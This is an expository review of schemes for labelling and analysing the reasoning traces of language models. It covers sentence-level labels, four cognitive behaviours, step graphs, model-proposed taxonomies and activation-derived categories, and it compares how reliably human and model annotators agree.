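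Under the guidebook, only a sentence such as "Maybe we can try ..." counts as Explore, and the attempt itself goes under Analyze, Implement or Verify. The profile gives the share of R1's text that proposes ideas or states judgments. It greatly understates how much R1 writes while trying ideas out, and probably how much it writes while checking results. The paragraph labels from the SAT study could measure these longer stretches, and they are closer to what Schoenfeld meant by an episode. Li, Fan and colleagues dropped them because a single, uniform unit is easier to count and compare across models.

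### The pattern over time

To see when each kind of sentence occurs, the ThinkARM team divided every response into 25 stretches of equal length, which for an average R1 response is 370 tokens each. For each label and stretch they calculated:

share = tokens with the label in this stretch / tokens with the label in the whole response

They then compared the curves for the eight labels. The reasoning models broadly move from analysis to execution to checking. Read drops sharply after the start, while Analyze and Plan decline more gradually. Explore is also more common early on, and Implement peaks in the middle. Verify rises steadily towards the end. Monitor is most common at the beginning and the end, and Answer is close to zero until the last part of the response.

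Each curve adds up to 1, so its height shows when a label occurs, not how common it is. Suppose a response has 100 tokens of Verify, 40 of them in the last stretch, and 3,000 tokens of Implement, 90 of them in the last stretch. In that stretch, the Verify curve is at 40% and the Implement curve is at 3%, even though there is more than twice as much Implement text as Verify text. The rise in Verify therefore does not mean that models spend the end of a trace mostly on checking.

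Answer sentences become more frequent late in the trace, even though the bloom cycle already ends in an interim answer. Under the guidebook, provisional answers can be labelled Answer, but a conclusion that comes directly from a calculation, such as "therefore, the sum of all possible values is 5", counts as Implement. Many interim answers are probably labelled Implement for this reason. R1 may also need most of the trace to find its first answer to an olympiad problem.

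Li, Fan and colleagues call the pattern a "cognitive heartbeat", which is misleading because a heartbeat repeats and this progression happens once per response. They argue that the pattern does not come from averaging over different kinds of problems, since the shares of the eight labels are similar across seven branches of mathematics, but these shares don't show the order in which the labels occur. The figures are also hard to reconcile with those for individual models, because Monitor takes up at least 4.9% of the text in every branch but only about 3% in the model that uses it most.

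An average can also hide movement back and forth within a trace, so the team looked at short sequences of labels. They used mutual information to measure how well each sequence distinguishes a reasoning model's trace from the final answer it writes afterwards. The measure is zero if knowing whether a sequence occurs gives no clue to where the text comes from. Explore followed by Monitor scored highest, and Verify followed by Explore came second. The team infers that checks in a trace often lead to new ideas instead of ending the work.

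This is plausible for R1, which often reopens questions it has settled. However, the test exaggerates the contrast because it records only whether a sequence occurs, not how often. Traces are usually much longer than final answers, so they have more chances to contain any given pair of labels. Counting occurrences per hundred sentences would give a fairer comparison.

### Four behaviours

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had a narrower aim, to explain why two small models of about the same size responded so differently to the same reinforcement learning. They trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started out badly, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

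The researchers suspected that Qwen already had useful habits for the training to strengthen. They defined four:

- **Verification** is the systematic checking of results along the way ("Let's verify this result by ...").
- **Backtracking** is explicitly giving up or revising an approach after finding an error ("This approach won't work because ...").
- **Subgoal setting** breaks a problem into manageable steps ("To solve this, we first need to ...").
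- **Backward chaining** works from the desired result back to what is given ("To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by ...").

In one of their games, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. A player who reasons that 32 is 8 × 4, and so looks for a way to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3, is chaining backwards and has set a subgoal. The solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A player who tries 30 + 4 − 3, notices that the result is 31 and abandons that attempt has verified a result and backtracked.

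Gandhi and colleagues chose these four because they depart from linear reasoning and are easy to recognise in text. They say the list is not exhaustive, and mention making analogies and recognising what one already knows as other candidates. Before any training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. This fitted their suspicion, which they then tested by teaching Llama the behaviours.

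They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to count the distinct occurrences of each behaviour in each response. They gave it four questions, one per behaviour, each with some examples. This produces only four numbers per response, which makes the method quick enough to follow a model throughout its training.

The four behaviours distinguish re-checking an answer (verification) from abandoning a method (backtracking), which is useful for R1. The four stages count both as reconstruction. They also have no counterpart to backward chaining, which would mostly be labelled Analyze under Schoenfeld's scheme. Schoenfeld's scheme has no label for backtracking either, though it might appear as a sequence such as Verify followed by Explore.

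The counts don't show where in a response a behaviour occurs or how much text it takes up, and most of the text receives no label. They also include only the checks that the model writes out. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another, without such remarks, until it found the right one. Presumably it was still comparing each result with the target, but GPT-4o-mini had no sentence to count. A lower count can therefore mean that a model checks less or only that it writes down fewer of its checks.

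Other researchers have since adopted the four behaviours as a standard checklist, including for tasks quite unlike Countdown. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used them to compare a 15-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. They had GPT-5.4 split the model's traces for the 2025 AIME into steps and classify each one. To label every step, they had to add four categories: problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer and non-productive.

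The original four behaviours, designed to capture departures from linear reasoning, covered only about 11% of the steps the model wrote for competition problems before training and 17% afterwards. Most of the covered steps were verification or backtracking. Backward chaining, which comes naturally in a game with a known target, never exceeded 1% of steps.

The non-productive category, which fell from 21% to 14%, is meant to code something like rumination directly, without relying on repeated wording. It covers filler, repeated statements of the answer and rederivations of results already established in the trace. Rederivations are hard to distinguish from verification. When R1 repeats its sum in the robe problem and gets 3 again, a coder could call the step a check because it might have exposed a mistake, or non-productive because it found none.

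### Graphs of steps

The label Verify shows that a model is checking something, but not what. That hardly matters in the robe trace, which has only one result to check, but in the seating problem R1's cycles give conflicting answers, so a reader needs to know which result each check concerns. *ReasoningFlow*, which Jinu Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 after a preview the year before, adds this information by turning a trace into a graph. Its nodes are steps, and its labelled edges point from earlier steps to later ones.

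A node is usually a sentence, but annotators split a sentence if its parts serve different purposes. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" is split into a result and a plan. The three main node labels, out of eight, are Reasoning (inferences and calculations), Planning (what to do next) and Reflection (comments on earlier steps). The others are Fact (general knowledge from outside the problem), Restatement, Assumption (a premise that may be false), Example and Conclusion (an interim or final answer). The user's text has a separate label, Context.

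The 14 edge labels fall into four groups.

| Group | Labels | What the edge connects to a step |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | The premises, plan, earlier statement, general fact or concept that it draws on |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | For a plan: what prompted it, the result it will check, the larger plan it belongs to or the plan it replaces |
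| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | For a comment: the step it is about |
| Validate | support, attack | An earlier statement that it agrees with or contradicts |

A step may have several incoming edges. The coder should include just enough premises for a reader to judge whether the step is correct.

The preview of *ReasoningFlow* contains a convenient example from QwQ-32B-Preview, another open reasoning model from Alibaba. An object approaches a stationary observer at 0.6 times the speed of light and emits a wave at 500 Hz. The question is what frequency the observer receives. Cut down to seven steps and coded with the 2026 labels, the end of the trace looks roughly like this:

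| Step | Content | Node label | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question | Context | |
| 1 | The frequency is multiplied by √((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c)) | Fact | |
| 2 | √(1.6 / 0.4) = 2 | Reasoning | infer from 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 500 Hz × 2 = 1,000 Hz | Conclusion | infer from 0 and 2 |
| 4 | "Wait, is that correct?" | Reflection | uncertain from 3 |
| 5 | "Let me double-check the formula." | Planning | verify from 3 |
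| 6 | The same formula, recalled a second time | Fact | execute from 5, support from 1 |
| 7 | So the result should be correct | Reasoning | infer from 6, support from 3 |

The "infer" edges lead back from step 3 to steps 2, 1 and 0, which together make up the argument for 1,000 Hz. Steps 4 to 7 come after the answer and contribute nothing to it. They confirm the formula in step 1, but no edge connects the calculation in step 2 to any part of the check. The reassurance in step 7 therefore covers more than the model checked. The four-stage taxonomy would class steps 4 to 7 as one reconstruction cycle, and sentence labels alone would not show which part of the solution the model had not checked.

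Once a trace is a graph, a program can find a behaviour by searching for its shape. In the preview, verification is a pattern of three nodes: a result, a plan to check it, and a later step that follows from the plan and supports or contradicts the result. Steps 3, 5 and 7 fit this pattern. The pattern also covers checks in the middle of a solution. The 2026 paper calls these local verification and finds them about three times as common as checks of a final answer.

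Proof by contradiction appears as an Assumption that a later Reasoning step attacks, while working through cases one at a time usually appears as a chain of Assumptions. Lee and colleagues found 161 instances of the first pattern and 2,514 of the second in 1,260 traces that five models, including R1, wrote for competition mathematics, science questions and debate topics. Neither the four stages nor Schoenfeld's episodes have a label for supposing something, so a statement that the model makes only for the sake of argument can easily look like an error.

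The graph could also help distinguish re-blooms from rumination. One rule requires an edge from each Conclusion to every later one that answers the same question, labelled "support" if they agree and "attack" if they do not. If the four results described earlier for the seating problem (720, 240, 240 and 480) all count as Conclusions, the rule produces six edges. Five are labelled "attack", and the only "support" edge joins the Conclusions of the two cycles that give 240.

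A "backtrack" edge would mark where R1 switches to another plan, and "restate" edges would mark where it returns to old material. Cycle 20, the doubtful re-bloom, could then have both an edge back to the plan in cycle 2 and "attack" edges from the earlier answers, so a coder would not have to decide whether the whole cycle is new.

Annotating traces in this much detail takes a lot of computation, because any earlier step could in principle connect to any later one. QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems average 456 nodes, which makes about 104,000 possible pairs, although a node typically has only one or two incoming edges. The team's annotator model looks for these edges one node at a time, so a single trace requires hundreds of queries. Graphs this large are also hard to read, so researchers mostly count small patterns in them. Those counts don't show the overall course of the trace, which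 the four stages and ThinkARM's curves do show. The edges also record only how a reader would connect the sentences. They are not evidence that the model used an earlier step to produce a later one, and measurements inside a model have matched them poorly.

A simpler alternative is to arrange the trace as a tree. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this automatically with LCoT2Tree, which they use mainly to predict whether an answer is correct. According to *ReasoningFlow*, LCoT2Tree's nodes are paragraphs, all of one type, and it has four types of edge. A first attempt forms a chain of paragraphs, and when the model goes back to check something or try another approach, a new branch starts from the paragraph it returns to. Unlike a list of cycles, the tree shows where each reconsideration starts, and it suits puzzles that involve a lot of trial and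 error.

In a tree, however, each node can have only one parent. Step 6 in the example carries out the plan in step 5 and also agrees with the formula in step 1, so a tree would have to drop one of these links. Paragraph-sized nodes are also too coarse to separate a result from the doubt that follows it in the same sentence.

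## Categories proposed by language models or extracted from activations

Whatever unit they code, these schemes mostly cover behaviour that researchers expected or had noticed in the traces they happened to read. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed list biases the analysis towards its designers' theories and hides behaviour they did not anticipate. A few months earlier, in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had raised the same objection to Gandhi's four behaviours. Pardinas and colleagues had to add categories to Gandhi's list, which supports the objection.

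Researchers can also develop their labels as they read the traces. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) used open coding, in which coders label whatever they see and group similar labels as they go. After building their list from about 300 traces, two coders applied it to 425 more. The traces that did not fit produced one new category, Style Check. Reading hundreds of traces this closely is slow, so other researchers have used language models for part of the work. For *TRACES* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote a free-form label for each step in 100 mathematics traces, and the researchers merged similar labels by hand.

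Lee and colleagues automated the merging too. A language model proposed 4,057 contrasts, such as "top-down" versus "bottom-up", from the traces of three models, one of them distilled from R1. A clustering program reduced these contrasts to six. Human annotators found the results reasonable in more than 90% of cases, compared with 51% for an analysis based on Gandhi's behaviours. Still, the method has its own assumption that strategies come in opposite pairs, so a trace that works top-down on one page and bottom-up on the next has to be classified as one or the other.

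### LOT: categories that tell two models apart

Chen and colleagues call their method the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy, or LOT. It derives categories by trying to distinguish two models that have answered the same questions. The annotator model is Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the method works as a loop:

1. The annotator model reads one trace from each model and lists differences in how they reason, giving each a name, a definition and an example. This list is the initial taxonomy.
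2. It labels 40 more pairs of traces with these categories, which turns each trace into a row of numbers.
3. A logistic classifier learns to predict from the numbers which model wrote a trace.
4. The classifier guesses who wrote each trace in a new pair. If it is wrong, the annotator model compares the two traces and adds categories for differences that the taxonomy lacks. The loop then returns to step 2.

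The loop ends when 20 rounds in a row produce no new category, or when it reaches a limit on the number of training samples. The annotator model receives each trace labeled with a codename for the model that produced it, such as "Omelet" for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Real names might have led the annotator to describe what it had learned about a model instead of what was in the trace.

There are two ways to turn a trace into numbers. The presence encoding records 1 if a category occurs anywhere in the trace and 0 if it does not. For the frequency encoding, the annotator model goes through the trace sentence by sentence and counts how often each category occurs, marking sentences that fit none as "not in taxonomy".

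The classifier gives each category a weight and adds up the results:

probability that model A wrote the trace = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...))

Here x₁ is the number recorded for the first category, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose the only category is "checks the format of the answer", with a weight of 0.5, and b is −2. A trace with one such check has an 18% probability of coming from model A, and a trace with eight has an 88% probability. The presence encoding records a 1 for both traces, so the classifier cannot separate them. Chen and colleagues found that presence was often not enough on difficult science and competition problems, where models seem to use similar strategies but in different amounts.

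Traces that the annotator model labelled before a category was added have no value for that category. LOT fills in a zero in the presence encoding and an estimate from similar traces in the frequency encoding. Chen and colleagues based their descriptions of the models on separate test traces so that the descriptions would not include these filled-in values.

The LOT study applied its method to 24,444 traces from 12 open models. These did not include R1 itself, but they did include one model distilled from R1 and another that a different team had built by further training an R1-distilled model.

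### What LOT found

The best-known example comes from graduate-level chemistry questions. The annotator model reported that two of Alibaba's text-only Qwen3 models "visualise" molecules. The models actually write out a compound's structural formula from its systematic name. For propan-2-ol, this would be CH₃–CH(OH)–CH₃, which shows which atoms are joined.

Another category appeared when the models had to predict the output of short Python functions. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus repeatedly checked that its answer was in the required format. In one trace, it had settled on 9 but kept rereading the instructions to put the answer inside tags and add no extra words. Chen and colleagues point out that training rewards a correct answer only if a program can extract it, which would make this habit useful. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

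Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose reasoning training used only programming data, tried to solve 20% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500 by writing Python functions and tracing their execution by hand. Qwen3-8B did something similar on 2% of the problems, and only when the question contained code for a diagram.

A fixed scheme would still label these behaviours. Under Schoenfeld's labels, writing out a formula would probably be Analyze or Implement, and tracing a Python function would be Implement. The format checks would count as verification in almost any scheme. But the fixed labels don't distinguish checking a solution from checking its format, so a model with a high verification count may be spending much of its effort on checking tags.

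Other categories resemble those in the hand-made schemes. Smaller Qwen3 models often re-evaluated the same information, such as by repeatedly stating that the net field inside a conductor is zero. Marjanović and colleagues would call this rumination. The smaller models also kept switching between hypotheses without committing to any, which resembles abandonment.

Another category, the inconsistent application of scientific principles, has no counterpart in the earlier schemes. Those schemes label a step by its purpose, whether or not the step is correct, but this category requires the annotator model to judge the science. An annotator error could therefore look like a trait of the model being described.

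LOT usually identifies which model wrote a trace more accurately than a classifier that uses Gandhi's four behaviours, but the comparison favours LOT. In one set of runs it used about 18 categories on average, chosen because they separated the two models. Gandhi and colleagues chose their four behaviours for a different purpose.

LOT's aim of telling two models apart also limits what it can find. If both models restate the question at the start of every trace, naming that habit doesn't help to distinguish them, so LOT can leave it out, although the four-stage taxonomy describes exactly this sort of regularity. LOT doesn't collect all the differences either. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it can stop once it has found enough of them to identify which model wrote a trace. A LOT taxonomy is a list of contrasts between two particular models, and comparing the same model with a different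 one could produce a different list.

### Grouping sentences by their activations

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) start from the model's activations. They needed categories for an experiment on steering models without reasoning training, and wanted to find them without deciding beforehand what they should be.

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In the smallest R1-distilled model, the list has 1,536 entries. Venhoff and colleagues collected traces for 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from physics to law, and split the traces into 430,122 sentences. They averaged the activations over the tokens in each sentence to represent it as a single list of numbers, x.

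They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild x from a few ingredients:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line calculates a score for each category, keeps the three highest and sets the rest to zero. The second line multiplies each of those three categories' directions by its score and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂. Suppose there are 15 categories and a sentence's three highest scores are 6 on category 4, 2 on category 9 and 1 on category 12. The network has to approximate the sentence's x using only those three scores, and the sentence belongs mainly to category 4.

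Researchers usually give a sparse autoencoder many more components than the activations have entries, to separate thousands of fine-grained features. Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 50. With so few, each component has to represent something that many sentences share, so the autoencoder in effect sorts sentences into groups.

The groups have no names at this point. To name one, Venhoff and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the group's 100 highest-scoring sentences and 100 random sentences from it. They asked the model for a short title and a description of what the category includes and excludes.

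To choose the number of categories, they tried ten sizes at each of six layers in every model, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, helped to score the results in three ways:

- **Consistency** measures how well GPT-4.1-mini can use a category's description to tell which sentences belong to it.
- **Completeness** is its average rating, from 0 to 10, of how well sentences fit the category they are in.
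- **Independence** is the share of pairs of categories that it considers clearly different in function.

Larger sets of categories often scored well, but the improvement tended to level off between 10 and 20 categories, and Venhoff and colleagues chose settings near that point. The completeness score would fall if many sentences had been forced into the wrong category. It would barely change if a rare kind of step had no category of its own, because the few sentences of that kind contribute little to the average.

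### The categories of an R1-distilled model

The table shows all 15 categories for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column gives the closest of ThinkARM's eight labels, based on the definitions in the two schemes. Several matches are only approximate.

| Category | Typical sentence or wording | Closest ThinkARM label |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | "Okay, so I need to figure out ..." | Read |
| Stating given problem data | "The given data is ..." | Read |
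| Memory retrieval | "I remember ..." | Analyze |
| Recalling scientific laws and formulas | "It's defined as the ratio of stress to strain ..." | Analyze |
| Recalling formulas | A formula on its own | Analyze |
| Stating legal rules | "The plain view doctrine requires ..." | Analyze |
| Inferring causal effects | "... if it's more expensive for banks to borrow, they'll borrow less" | Analyze |
| Computational step initiation | "Let me compute this step by step." | Plan |
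| Evaluating expressions | "3⁴ mod 7 is 4" | Implement |
| Intermediate numerical computations | "1.38 * 273 is approximately 376.74" | Implement |
| Proposing explanations | "This could mean ..." | Explore |
| Enumerating additional factors | "I should also consider the impact on inflation." | Explore |
| Verifying intermediate results | "Hmm, that seems correct." | Verify |
| Expressing uncertainty | "I'm not sure" | Monitor |
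| Drawing conclusions | "So, putting it all together ..." | Answer |

All eight labels have at least one counterpart among the groups that Venhoff and colleagues found. This gives some support to the labels, which researchers had adapted from recordings of people, because Venhoff and colleagues used a completely different method. The two schemes differ mainly in their level of detail. Analyze alone corresponds to five of the groups, two of which, both for recalling formulas, are so similar that a human coder would probably merge them.

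The hand-made schemes have no specific label for stating legal rules, inferring causal effects or enumerating additional factors. This may be due mainly to subject matter rather than method, since MMLU-Pro includes law and economics, while Li and colleagues coded only mathematics. People reading traces about contract law would presumably notice the model reciting legal rules, just as the coders of programming traces noticed style checks. A fair comparison of fixed and derived categories would have to use the same traces for both.

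The lists for the four R1-distilled models all lack three important categories from the hand-made schemes: abandoning an approach, working backwards from a goal, and ruminating. The nearest category is "reevaluation signals" in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's list. Its most typical sentence is "Wait, but wait.", which expresses doubt, but the model may not go on to change course.

One reason is that these behaviours depend on how a step relates to others. A sum worked out for the fifth time looks the same as the first, and is redundant only because of the earlier text. LOT's annotator model can detect the repetition because it reads the whole trace. Activations also carry information about earlier text, but an autoencoder with 15 components reduces its error most by representing common kinds of sentence, so a rare behaviour is unlikely to get its own component.

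Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, found backtracking in the 1.5-billion-parameter model using an autoencoder with 2,048 components, trained on activations at the line breaks between steps. To interpret the components, they had GPT-5 sort the steps into reflection, backtracking and "other", then looked for the components most active in each class. Reflection and backtracking overlapped considerably, and both were much easier to separate from "other" than from each other. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* also reports features for behaviours such as backtracking, using autoencoders on activations from the full R1. The activations evidently contain information about backtracking, but Zhang and colleagues needed to define the category in advance to find it.

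The number of categories also matters. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Venhoff and colleagues settled on only five: numeric computation, conditional reasoning, problem restatement, metacognitive markers and recall of domain knowledge. None of these covers checking results. The model learned from the same R1 traces as the 32-billion-parameter version, so the missing category does not mean that it never checks its work. Its checks must fall into the other categories, and some are probably among the metacognitive markers, which include "Wait" and "Hmm".

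### How far these methods escape human expectations

LOT begins with an empty taxonomy, but its prompt for adding categories gives the annotator model Gandhi's four behaviours as examples. It also lists steps to analyse, including "problem definition" and "reconstruction", two of the four stages that Marjanović and colleagues named. The prompt presents all of these only as guidelines, and the model can go beyond them, as it did with categories such as writing Python. But because verification was one of the examples, its reappearance in LOT's taxonomy is weak evidence that the category is a natural one.

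Chen and colleagues ran LOT five times with different random seeds to check whether the categories were due to chance. Each run compared the same two models, an R1-distilled one and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. The runs produced 93 categories, which fell into 17 themes, and most themes appeared in at least four runs. This suggests the categories were not mainly due to chance, but every run used the same annotator model and prompt, so any bias in either would also have recurred across runs.

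Venhoff and colleagues claim that their method avoids both manual assumptions and those of a language model. This is a fair description of the grouping, because the autoencoder is not given a definition of a reasoning step, but it is too strong for the naming. They prompt o4-mini for the "cognitive function" of the sentences, and the prompt has an optional section with five example categories. Many descriptions in the published lists exclude the same five things, namely planning, uncertainty, assumptions, definitions and hypotheses, which suggests that o4-mini was given a set of examples and defined its categories to exclude them.

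The names depend on the question, as a small test shows. A human annotator named 15 groups from another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, without seeing o4-mini's titles. Eight names matched fully, six matched in part, and one did not match. Where they differed, the human tended to describe the subject matter and o4-mini the type of reasoning. For one group, the human wrote "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues prefer names for the type of reasoning because these suit their purpose. The sentences fit both kinds of name, so the autoencoder may have grouped them by topic, function or a mixture of the two.

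Categories extracted from activations could also reflect vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that autoencoders had picked out as typical of reasoning. When they inserted a few of the words most closely associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features activated, depending on the model and dataset. For the features that these words did not activate, they could write paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but no longer activated the feature. In their mathematical analysis, an autoencoder limited to a few components tends to keep a stable cue such as "wait" and lose the many ways of reconsidering something.

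Ma and colleagues studied much larger autoencoders and chose their features differently, so their percentages do not apply to a set of 15 sentence categories. The same concern still applies, because many of the category descriptions rely on stock openings such as "I remember" or "Let me", and the average activation of a sentence as short as "Wait, but wait." reflects little besides the cue words.

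The categories may not be distinct inside the reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues first tried to measure independence by comparing the directions the autoencoder assigned to different categories. These directions were nearly parallel, with similarities close to 1, so the measure could not distinguish good sets of categories from bad ones. They replaced it with a score from GPT-4.1-mini based on the written descriptions. The independence score therefore shows that o4-mini wrote descriptions with different meanings, not that the reasoning model represents 15 separate kinds of step.

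Venhoff and colleagues think a sentence taxonomy designed by hand would probably have worked about as well in their own experiment as the one they used.

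## How reliably the labels can be assigned

A count of "verification" means little if a second coder would have picked out different sentences, whether researchers chose the categories in advance or extracted them from activations. Published checks either compare people with each other, to test whether the definitions are clear enough to follow, or compare an annotator model with people, to test whether it can replace a human coder. The second kind of check matters because annotator models labelled most of the text in the large studies.

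Three studies from October 2026 add figures for other kinds of traces. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026), people sorted segments of programming traces into six categories, such as diagnosis and verification. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026), annotator models divided programming traces from an updated R1 and a distilled model into eight kinds of action. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), two people classified whole answers to logic questions by style of reasoning, such as formal or everyday.

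The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for *ReasoningFlow* and versions of kappa for the others. Where researchers tested several annotator models, it shows the best result.

| Study | What the coders labelled | People with people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReasoningFlow*, nodes | 1,657 steps from 31 traces | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| *ReasoningFlow*, edges | 122,630 pairs of steps from the same traces | 0.92 | 0.68 |
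| Li and colleagues (ThinkARM) | 7,067 sentences about 9 olympiad problems | – | 0.83 |
| Yin and colleagues | A random sample of programming traces | – | 0.82 |
| Huang and colleagues, trial | 92 segments from 8 programming traces | 0.79 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, main sample | 3,943 segments from 104 programming traces | 0.57 | – |
| Ozeki and colleagues, reasoning model | 34 whole traces | 0.29 | – |
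| Ozeki and colleagues, non-reasoning model | 34 whole answers | 0.15 | – |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Stages in 400 traces | None reported | None reported |

Researchers commonly treat labels as reliable when alpha is above 0.8, and as good enough only for tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.8. The table can't be used to rank the schemes, because their texts, units and numbers of labels differ.

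### Agreement between people

*ReasoningFlow* reports the highest agreement, but its coders also had the most help. Four of the paper's authors did the coding, two to each trace, and people who design a scheme share an understanding of it that a written guide may not convey. One of them had already divided the traces into nodes, so the coders could not disagree about where a step began or ended. The agreement figures show that two experts who start from the same steps can label and connect them consistently. They are not a direct test on R1, because the traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview.

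The alpha of 0.92 for edges means that the two coders mostly drew the same edges and gave them the same labels. Nearly all of the 122,630 pairs have no edge between them, but alpha corrects for the agreement that this alone would produce.

Huang and colleagues tested their categories twice, and the coders agreed less the second time. After developing the categories on 48 traces, they had three people independently label 92 segments from eight new ones. All three agreed on 70 segments (76%), with a kappa of 0.79. Even after the coders discussed their disagreements and refined the rules, two of them agreed on only 68.6% of segments in the main sample, and kappa fell to 0.57.

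The researchers attribute the drop to cases on the boundary between categories. The trial was also small, and its traces had about 12 segments each, compared with 38 in the main sample. Shorter traces may digress less and be easier to label. A third coder labelled the 1,240 disputed segments, and all three coders then settled them by discussion. The final labels are probably better than either original coder's, but another team might have settled many of them differently.

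Few other schemes have had even one such test. *ReasoningFlow* describes a lack of agreement checks as a limitation of "all of this work" on the structure of traces, but its comparison table lists such checks for two earlier schemes, PARC, which links each step to its premises, and Thought Anchors, which labels sentences by function. The two statements are compatible if "all of this work" refers only to the schemes in the paper's preceding paragraph (the four-stage taxonomy, LCoT2Tree and another tree-based scheme called ReJump), since the table lists no agreement checks for those three.

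The narrower claim in the caption is that only *ReasoningFlow* combines detailed labels for both steps and links with a test of agreement. This is consistent with the table, which omits ThinkARM. In the body of their paper, Li and colleagues report how well models agree with people on ThinkARM's labels, but not how well two people agree with each other.

### Annotator models against human labels

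GPT-5, which labelled the full ThinkARM collection, matched the human label on 86.3% of the test sentences. GPT-4.1 matched it on 86.1%, and the two Gemini models that Li and colleagues tried scored 81% and 83%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree on the same sentences. GPT-5 would be nearly as good as a second human coder if people agreed on 88% of them, but much worse if they agreed on 98%.

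At the same error rate, GPT-5 would have mislabelled about 56,000 of the 410,991 sentences in the full collection. These errors largely cancel out in a label's overall share if sentences wrongly receive the label as often as they wrongly miss it. Otherwise they skew the share, and an accuracy figure can't be used to tell which is the case.

Overall accuracy also reveals little about rare labels, such as Monitor, because mistakes on so few sentences barely change the total.

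In *ReasoningFlow*, models labelled the same steps as human coders, so the two can be compared directly. For node labels, the best model agreed with people (0.82) almost as much as people agreed with each other (0.89). The gap was far larger for edges, at 0.68 against 0.92. The paper also reports F1 scores, which for edges combine the share of the model's edges that are right with the share of the human edges that it finds. The best F1 score was 0.865 for nodes and 0.646 for edges. A model would get about the same edge score if 65% of its edges were right and it found 65% of the human ones.

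Such errors compound when researchers search a graph for patterns. If a model has a 65% chance of finding each edge, independently of the others, it will find only about 42% of two-edge patterns. The model's common mistakes include misreading "attack" edges, which the team uses to identify corrections and proofs by contradiction.

Some of the published graphs are probably less accurate than these scores suggest. The team used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label edges because it had scored best, but the service repeatedly failed on 289 of the 1,260 traces (23%). The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did all the labelling for those traces. Its alpha for edges was 0.61, below the conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions.

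Measured agreement also depends on how people check the model's labels. One person reviewed and corrected the model's annotations for 30 of the automatically labelled traces. The model's F1 score for edges was 0.869 against these corrected versions, compared with 0.646 against annotations people had made from scratch. The two sets of traces differed, which may explain some of the gap. But the team also expects coding from scratch to produce lower agreement, presumably because a reviewer tends to leave a plausible label alone.

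The only check on the four-stage taxonomy's labels has been an inspection of GPT-4o's tags, which Marjanović and colleagues did "to ensure adequate annotation". Inspecting tags is easier than tagging a trace from scratch, and it would catch obvious errors, such as a missing final decision. But it would not show how often a person working from an untagged trace would have started the first reconstruction cycle somewhere else. Because the annotation prompt fixes the order of the main stages, most disagreement would probably be about where cycles begin, which determines their number and length.

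Yin and colleagues had two people relabel a random sample of traces, and their labels agreed well with the models' (kappa of 0.82). Kappa compares labels for the same units, so the two people presumably kept the models' division of the text into actions. If so, the figure does not measure whether people would have divided the text the same way.

### Why coders disagree

Boundaries are difficult even when a scheme works with sentences, since someone still has to decide whether to split a sentence that does two things. When a model divided the test traces for *ReasoningFlow*, nearly all of its mismatches with the human division involved this decision. The model split a sentence that the human had left whole about twice as often as the reverse. The team compared some of the resulting graphs by eye and judged that the overall structure survived. Counts are more sensitive than structure, because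 an extra split adds a node.

Coders also have to infer the purpose of a step from its wording. One test trace includes the statement that Z is a midpoint, so "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X". One coder labelled this Reasoning, because it draws an inference from a given fact, and the other labelled it Planning, because it describes what comes next. The disagreement also affects the edge to the next step, which would execute a plan but follow from an inference.

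Words such as "wait" are especially unreliable clues to a sentence's label. Under the *ReasoningFlow* guide, coders imagine removing a sentence that sounds like a comment, and they label it Reflection if the solution is still logically complete without it. "This is confusing" is therefore Reflection, but "Wait, water cannot be liquid at 1000 K" is Reasoning because it contains a fact that the argument may need.

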